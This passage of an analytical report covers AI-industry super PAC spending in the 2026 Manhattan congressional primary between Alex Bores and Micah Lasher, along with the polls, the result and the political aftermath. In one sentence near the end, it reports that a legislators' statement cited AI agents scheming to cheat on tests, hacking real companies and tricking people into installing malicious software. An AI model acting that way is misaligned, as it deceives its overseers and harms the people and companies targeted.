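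Fast Company spoke to two current and three former Palantir employees who considered the campaign against Bores opportunistic, according to an extract in Briefly's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*. Some believed the advertisements misrepresented his record, and others believed Palantir's approach to ICE had changed since he left. Several thought the dispute had more to do with politics inside the technology industry than with immigration.

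Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of "false and defamatory statements". It also wrote to the television stations, which can refuse an outside group's advertisements but cannot censor a candidate's own. The campaign complained that Think Big had bought the airtime late on a Friday, leaving stations no chance to withdraw the advertisement over the weekend.

Think Big did not back down, and Vlasto accused Bores of hypocrisy. He demanded that Bores disclose which products he had worked on and for which clients, whether ICE had used them, and what Palantir had paid him. The questions were reasonable, but Think Big had already claimed in its advertisement to know the answers.

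Leading the Future had its own link to Palantir, because one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded the company. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big, which was part of the same network.

### What Bores's supporters advertised

The groups supporting Bores mostly responded with advertisements about the people opposing him. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers and progressive groups, spent $250,000 on its first two videos, which were about how badly AI billionaires wanted him to lose (Wimbish). Other advertisements presented him as standing up to Big Tech while right-wing billionaires tried to buy the seat.

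AI came up in the campaign mainly as the reason a candidate had enemies. A voter could see many of either side's advertisements without learning what a frontier model is or what the RAISE Act requires. Both networks existed because of AI policy, but they evidently judged that deportations and Trump's donors would be more persuasive to Manhattan Democrats.

### Whether Bores was the industry's own candidate

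After the money for Bores overtook the money against him, his opponents began using that support against him. Vlasto said Leading the Future had predicted from the start that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds would spend millions on him. Schlossberg told Bores at a debate, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and said the contest had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors. Both remarks are from an Associated Press story published in Newsday.

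Bores answered, "This isn't one company versus another, this is one ideology versus another". He said his supporters included teachers, progressive activists, AI safety advocates and technology workers. Carson also denied that his group was Anthropic's tool and said it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before the company gave anything.

The order of events supports Bores's side. Leading the Future picked him as a target three months before Anthropic's first gift. Larsen, an Anthropic investor, said he joined in because of what he called OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. The outside groups also didn't need Bores to win to get a member they found acceptable. Carson said "We win either way" because he thought Lasher was also very good on AI.

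Employees of several AI companies donated directly to Bores, including employees of OpenAI, whose president was funding the campaign against him. Companies may not give to federal candidates, but their employees may, within limits. In Transformer's count from before the primary, Anthropic employees had made 56 contributions to Bores worth $186,000. Google employees had given $73,800, OpenAI employees $57,500, Microsoft employees $23,000 and Meta employees $16,250. Anthropic employees gave just over half of the total of about $357,000.

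The AI industry's best-funded political group spent $8 million trying to defeat Bores, so he was not the candidate of the industry as a whole. The charge that he was the candidate of one part of it is harder to dismiss. The RAISE Act regulates Anthropic too, but Anthropic was publicly asking for rules of this kind, so the law is weak evidence that he was independent of the company. Public First Action does not name its donors, so outsiders cannot rule out that other people with money in AI companies paid for much of the advertising.

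Transformer reported that a government accountability group thought Dream NYC's ties to the Bores campaign were close enough to raise concerns about illegal coordination. This was not a finding that anyone had broken the law.

### A local primary in the national press

Bores had some national standing before the spending began. He told The Nation (2026) that Time magazine had put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Few outlets cover a state legislator's first run for Congress week by week, but the spending gave them a reason to. CNBC reported on him when Leading the Future named him as its target in November 2025, and CNN did so when the first advertisement appeared in December. His campaign welcomed the coverage. In an interview with WIRED that November, Bores sarcastically thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in raising the issue.

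The same thing happened on a larger scale in June. Izaguirre's report on the PIX11 debate turned quickly to Bores and the industry money for and against him. In the last days before the vote, The Nation ran a long article on how AI had changed his campaign, and public radio stations described the race as a proxy war. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) still treated the primary as a test of AI money the day after the vote. Such reports usually gave a sentence or two to Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher, which was more than Think Big spent.

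Most of these stories were about the money. Coverage on this scale is good evidence that a fight between rich donors interests journalists, but much weaker evidence that readers in the district were thinking about AI safety.

### OpenAI keeps its distance

OpenAI objected to being portrayed as one of the two sides in a proxy war. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company said it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate. It said that Brockman and his wife had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations". The company also criticised astroturfing, which is disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

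According to Transformer, OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the super PAC in the weeks before, including at a tense meeting in May with Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. Several were pleased with the statement, but Transformer wrote that it left out too much. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and people in AI policy circles believed he had picked Vlasto to help run it. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied that when asked.

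Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had also told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement. Leamer may have been loosely counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's. But his remarks suggest that people inside the network distinguished less clearly between OpenAI and Brockman, its president, than OpenAI did in its statement.

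Leading the Future had opposed Bores's original bill for the RAISE Act, the law that started the dispute, but it accepted the version that Hochul negotiated. It endorsed the act around the time of OpenAI's statement. Think Big kept paying for advertisements against Bores until the week before the primary.

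## What the polls, the vote and later events show

In early March 2026 each network gave reporters a poll that appeared to show its advertising was working. Public First Action's poll had Bores in first place at 20%, a point ahead of Lasher. Leading the Future's had him at 11%, behind Schlossberg and Conway, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. A third poll, for Conway's campaign, also put Bores at 11%.

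### Polls of the district

The later polls are Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026), and a poll by AARP (2026), the lobby group for older Americans, which surveyed only Democrats aged 50 and over. All figures in the table except sample sizes are percentages.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
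|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 22–25 February | 300 | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| Conway's campaign | 25 February–2 March | 500 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| Public First Action | 26–27 February | 608 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| Hart Research Associates | 9–13 March | 404 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 28 |
| Emerson College Polling, for PIX11 | 16–17 May | 425 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |
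| AARP, aged 50 and over | 27 May–1 June | 416 | 21 | 32 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

The first three polls all date from the same nine days, so a change of opinion can't explain why they differ. Chance can't explain it either. The two AI networks' polls, with samples of 300 and 608, differed by nine points on Bores's share, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five.

A client can get a favorable poll result without anyone falsifying anything. Pollsters have to decide who counts as a likely voter and how to describe the candidates, and reasonable choices can produce different results. The client then decides whether to publish. If a group commissions three polls and releases only the most favorable one, that poll will probably overstate support for its side.

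Bias towards the client probably does not fully explain the difference, though. The two networks' polls disagreed even more about Lasher, who had 6% in one and 19% in the other, and Leading the Future had little to gain from making him look weak. A more likely cause is how closely the people in each sample were following the race. Hart Research Associates found Schlossberg ahead among all likely voters, but among those familiar with all four main candidates, Bores had 38%, Lasher 24% and Schlossberg 16%. A sample with more inattentive voters would therefore favour Schlossberg, who comes from a famous family, over Assembly members Bores and Lasher.

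By the time of Hart's poll, Think Big had spent nearly $2 million against Bores, yet 53% of likely voters had not heard, read or seen anything about him in the previous few weeks. Another 20% had received mostly negative information and 14% mostly positive. Bores and Lasher each had a positive rating from 37% of voters, but 17% felt negatively about Bores and only 6% about Lasher. The attacks may well have caused Bores's higher negative rating, but they may also have made him better known, since more voters could rate him than could rate Lasher. Hart did not name its client, but it asked about recent messages concerning only Bores, so the client was probably most interested in him.

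Brad Carson of Public First Action drew a stronger conclusion from his own group's poll. He told Transformer that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million on smearing Bores "and the result is that he's leading the primary". A single poll cannot support that, because measuring change requires the same firm to ask the same question twice. Hart's firm did so, and its 6–9 May poll found Bores up two points since March, to 21%, and Lasher, whom the AI industry had left alone, up six, to 20%.

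Emerson's poll is the easiest to trust, because a television station with no stake in who won paid for it. It showed Bores and Lasher almost level in May, with nearly a third of voters undecided. Men preferred Bores by 27% to 19%, and women preferred Lasher by 24% to 15%. Women made up 59% of likely voters in Hart's March sample, so the gender gap helped Lasher.

### What voters think about AI and how much it matters

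None of these polls, as published, shows how much AI mattered to voters in the district. Hart's questionnaire has no question about AI. Emerson reported voters' views on Mamdani, the economy and neighbourhood safety. AARP came closest by asking which issue mattered most to people's vote in the primary. Threats to democracy came first with 49%, followed by the cost of living with 9% and jobs and the economy with 8%. AI was not among the eleven possible answers, so voters who cared most about it had to choose something else. Some may have chosen threats to democracy, since Bores presented the AI money as an attempt by Trump's donors to buy the seat.

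National surveys find broad support for regulating AI. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). The share was 77% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 53% among Republicans. Bores put support for more regulation at 80%. A Johns Hopkins University survey cited by The Nation found strong support for more regulation even among the people who most appreciate AI. In a March NBC News poll, 57% of voters believed that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

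These questions measure which side people take, not how much weight the issue has when they vote. Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th, Rogelberg reported.

Large majorities can support a policy for decades without making it a priority when they vote. Gioino gives the example of gun control. Between 56% and 58% of Americans want stricter gun laws and almost 90% support background checks, yet Congress rarely acts. This is partly because many supporters of stricter laws vote on other issues, though people usually blame lobbying.

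Voters have not yet divided by party over AI the way they have over guns. In an April poll by The Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos, 51% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026). Bores made a similar point to Gioino, saying he thought most voters already had answers in their heads about Medicare, for example, but that with AI even the questions were "up for grabs". If he is right, a politician could still make the issue more important to voters, though that doesn't mean one had done so in Manhattan by June.

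### The count

Lasher won the primary with 41,940 votes (38.9%). Bores had 37,637 (34.9%), Schlossberg 11,719 (10.9%), Schwalbe 7,819 (7.2%) and Conway 6,588 (6.1%). The other three candidates and write-ins shared the remaining 2% of the 107,890 votes.

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes, so Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. Many factors could have decided a race that close. Schlossberg, Schwalbe and Conway together received six times as many votes as the margin, and nobody knows whether their supporters preferred Lasher or Bores. New York City uses ranked-choice voting only in elections for city offices, so voters for Congress could mark just one name.

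Lasher led Bores by 6,293 votes in Assembly districts 67 and 69, both on the West Side, while Bores led by 1,990 in the rest of the congressional district. Lasher represents the 69th in the Assembly, and the member for the 67th, Linda Rosenthal, had endorsed him. The loser of any close race comes out ahead if the winner's best areas are excluded, so Bores's lead elsewhere does not mean that Lasher was popular only on his home ground. Lasher also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, Bores's side of Central Park, that observers had expected Bores to win. Bores was strongest in younger neighbourhoods such as Kips Bay, Hudson Yards and Midtown.

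West Side candidates beat East Side rivals in two recent races, according to West Side Spirit's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026). Nadler beat Carolyn Maloney in 2022, after redistricting put them in the same district, and a West Side council member beat an East Side one for borough president in 2025. The political consultant Hank Sheinkopf told the paper that mapmakers had tilted the district towards the West Side, where more Democrats vote, to benefit Nadler. He also expected several East Side candidates to split that side's vote.

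On the eve of the primary, Lange counted 38,340 early ballots in *Predicting Every Block in New York City's Three Closest Congressional Races*, more than a third of the eventual total. The Upper West Side had cast 39% of them and the Upper East Side 29%. The median early voter was 63. Lange considered the district the last in the city where local institutions, such as political clubs, co-op boards and synagogue mailing lists, could still beat a national campaign. He wrote that if Bores won by breaking into the West Side and turning out young professionals, AI would have become a winning issue in a Democratic primary. He didn't think it was one yet, but he expected it to be by the next election cycle.

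Lange forecast that Lasher would beat Bores by 45% to 37%, a lead twice the actual margin. The race was closer because Lasher finished six points below his forecast, while Schwalbe, whom the forecast left out, took 7%. Bores also finished two points below his forecast, so the closer result does not suggest a late surge for him.

Walsh (2026), in *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won*, agreed with Lange about the clubs but went further, arguing that the AI proxy war was mostly a story journalists told themselves and that 60 years of neighbourhood organising decided the race. Walsh lives on the Upper West Side and was pleased with the result. The geography of the vote supports this argument but can't rule out AI as a factor. Lasher's own constituents, Nadler's oldest supporters, the strongest clubs and many older voters were all in the same few square miles of the West Side. The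 returns therefore don't show how much each of these mattered, or how much difference Bloomberg's money, the attack advertisements and the candidates' positions on AI made. AI also wasn't the only policy issue in the race, and the candidates' views on Israel were a key focus, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

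In Emerson's May poll, Bores had 48% of the combined support for him and Lasher. In the primary, he had 47% of their combined vote. The groups supporting him spent most of their money between the poll and the primary, but the balance between the two men stayed about the same. This is only rough evidence about the effect of the advertising, because about 180 people in the poll had picked either candidate, so Bores's true share in May could have been seven points higher or lower. He might also have lost ground without the money.

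### Rival readings of a narrow defeat

Before the vote, Carson told NOTUS that losing by a "very narrow margin" would prove there was political support for AI regulation, though he also warned against reading too much into one race. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, he later called the result "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for AI safety, because it had shown how much money the movement could raise. He raises that money, so he needed donors to think they had spent it well. The fundraising was real, but a narrow margin between two sponsors of the same AI law shows little about support for regulation.

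Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

Bores became much better known after Leading the Future attacked him, and the national coverage probably helped him raise money. But the timing of the polls doesn't fit very well with the idea that the attacks raised his support. In Leading the Future's own polling, Bores was still at 9% in early February, almost three months after the group named him as its target. Lasher was at 8% in the same poll and gained even more support than Bores by June, without an AI super PAC attacking him. Much of the rise in both men's support probably came from voters learning who the candidates were.

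Calvin also took Leading the Future's lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. Its election-night statement did not name Bores and promised to support candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". But the group may simply have seen no benefit in boasting about a result that gave the seat to another sponsor of the RAISE Act.

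Adam Kovacevich was more skeptical of claims of strategic victory. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. Kovacevich once worked on public policy at Google and now runs Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, so he has reason to play down public demand for regulation. He told Rogelberg that Public First Action had wanted to be able to say it elected a champion of AI regulation, and that it was too early to call either network's strategy a complete success or failure. He was not convinced that AI was a top priority for voters, and the Blue Rose ranking supports him on that point, at least nationally.

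Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI and was about to join OpenAI, wrote the day after the vote that it would not be "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. He thought Lasher might do the industry more harm because Lasher supported a moratorium on data centres. Bores had co-sponsored a shorter moratorium, so the difference Politico drew between the candidates was one of degree. Ball's criticism carries more weight than the same remark from Carson or Calvin would, because OpenAI's president was linked to the campaign against Bores.

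### Whether the spending deterred other politicians

Defeating one House candidate would hardly be worth $8 million to an industry, but Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. In November 2025 Leading the Future had promised to "aggressively oppose" policymakers across the country who got in its way. If the threat worked, politicians should have become more cautious about opposing the AI industry after June.

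In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them "when it comes to protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". According to Rogelberg, he pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores. He risked little by defying the companies, since he had just won one of the safest Democratic seats in the country. Because the seat is so safe, his victory in November also shows little about AI as an election issue. He takes office on 3 January 2027, so he has not yet voted on AI regulation in Congress.

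Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, faced a greater political risk because the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He responded by campaigning against AI super PACs and technology oligarchs. He won his race for the state Senate on the day Bores lost, and told Axios he would keep working on AI there.

Leading the Future's behaviour also suggests that its attack on Bores did not go as planned. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Two days after the primary, it announced $600,000 in support of Jay Feely, a Republican running for the House in Arizona.

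Carson, by contrast, said he would welcome another such fight and suggested Colorado, where Manny Rutinel was running for Congress after writing a state AI bill. By late June, AI super PACs had spent only $1 million supporting Rutinel, according to The Information. Public First also supported Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety law, for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. At that point, both networks were still spending on candidates, but they were not opposing each other in any other race, and no one had attacked another politician over an AI law.

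On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Wiener and two Illinois legislators, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen, also signed. The statement cited recent reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The companies would negotiate the framework together, third parties would be able to verify it, and cooperation would last until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for more capable systems.

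The framework asked much more of companies than New York's law, which lets each one set its own safety plan and develop AI as fast as it likes. But it was only a request, and the legislators proposed no penalties. They said they were turning to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that they did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation.

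The statement shows that these five were not intimidated, but they were the least likely to be, because all had already sponsored a frontier AI law and accepted the risk. A threat would be more likely to deter legislators who were considering their first AI bill, and a legislator who quietly drops an idea leaves no record of it. The available evidence therefore overrepresents politicians who spoke up.

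Bores told Gioino in September that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and that sixteen members of Congress had done so in the previous week alone. All were Democrats. The sixteen contacted him after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which suggests that news from the AI companies influenced them more than the primary had. The political climate had also begun to change before the vote. Politico noted in June that the White House was taking more interest in regulating frontier models and that OpenAI now supported mandatory federal reviews of them. Politicians who became bolder about AI in the autumn had several reasons to do so.

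Bores gave these figures while promoting Who Decides, a nonprofit he launched on 15 September with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. It had raised $10 million and aimed to raise another $20 million in 2027. He said it would work in 11 battleground states through organisations already active there and trusted by Democrats, rather than try to outspend Leading the Future. It would help these organisations develop their own positions on AI and agree on a minimum set of shared goals before the 2028 elections. Its model is the coalition of 55 organisations that supported the RAISE Act. Their concerns ranged from general AI policy to chatbots in schools.
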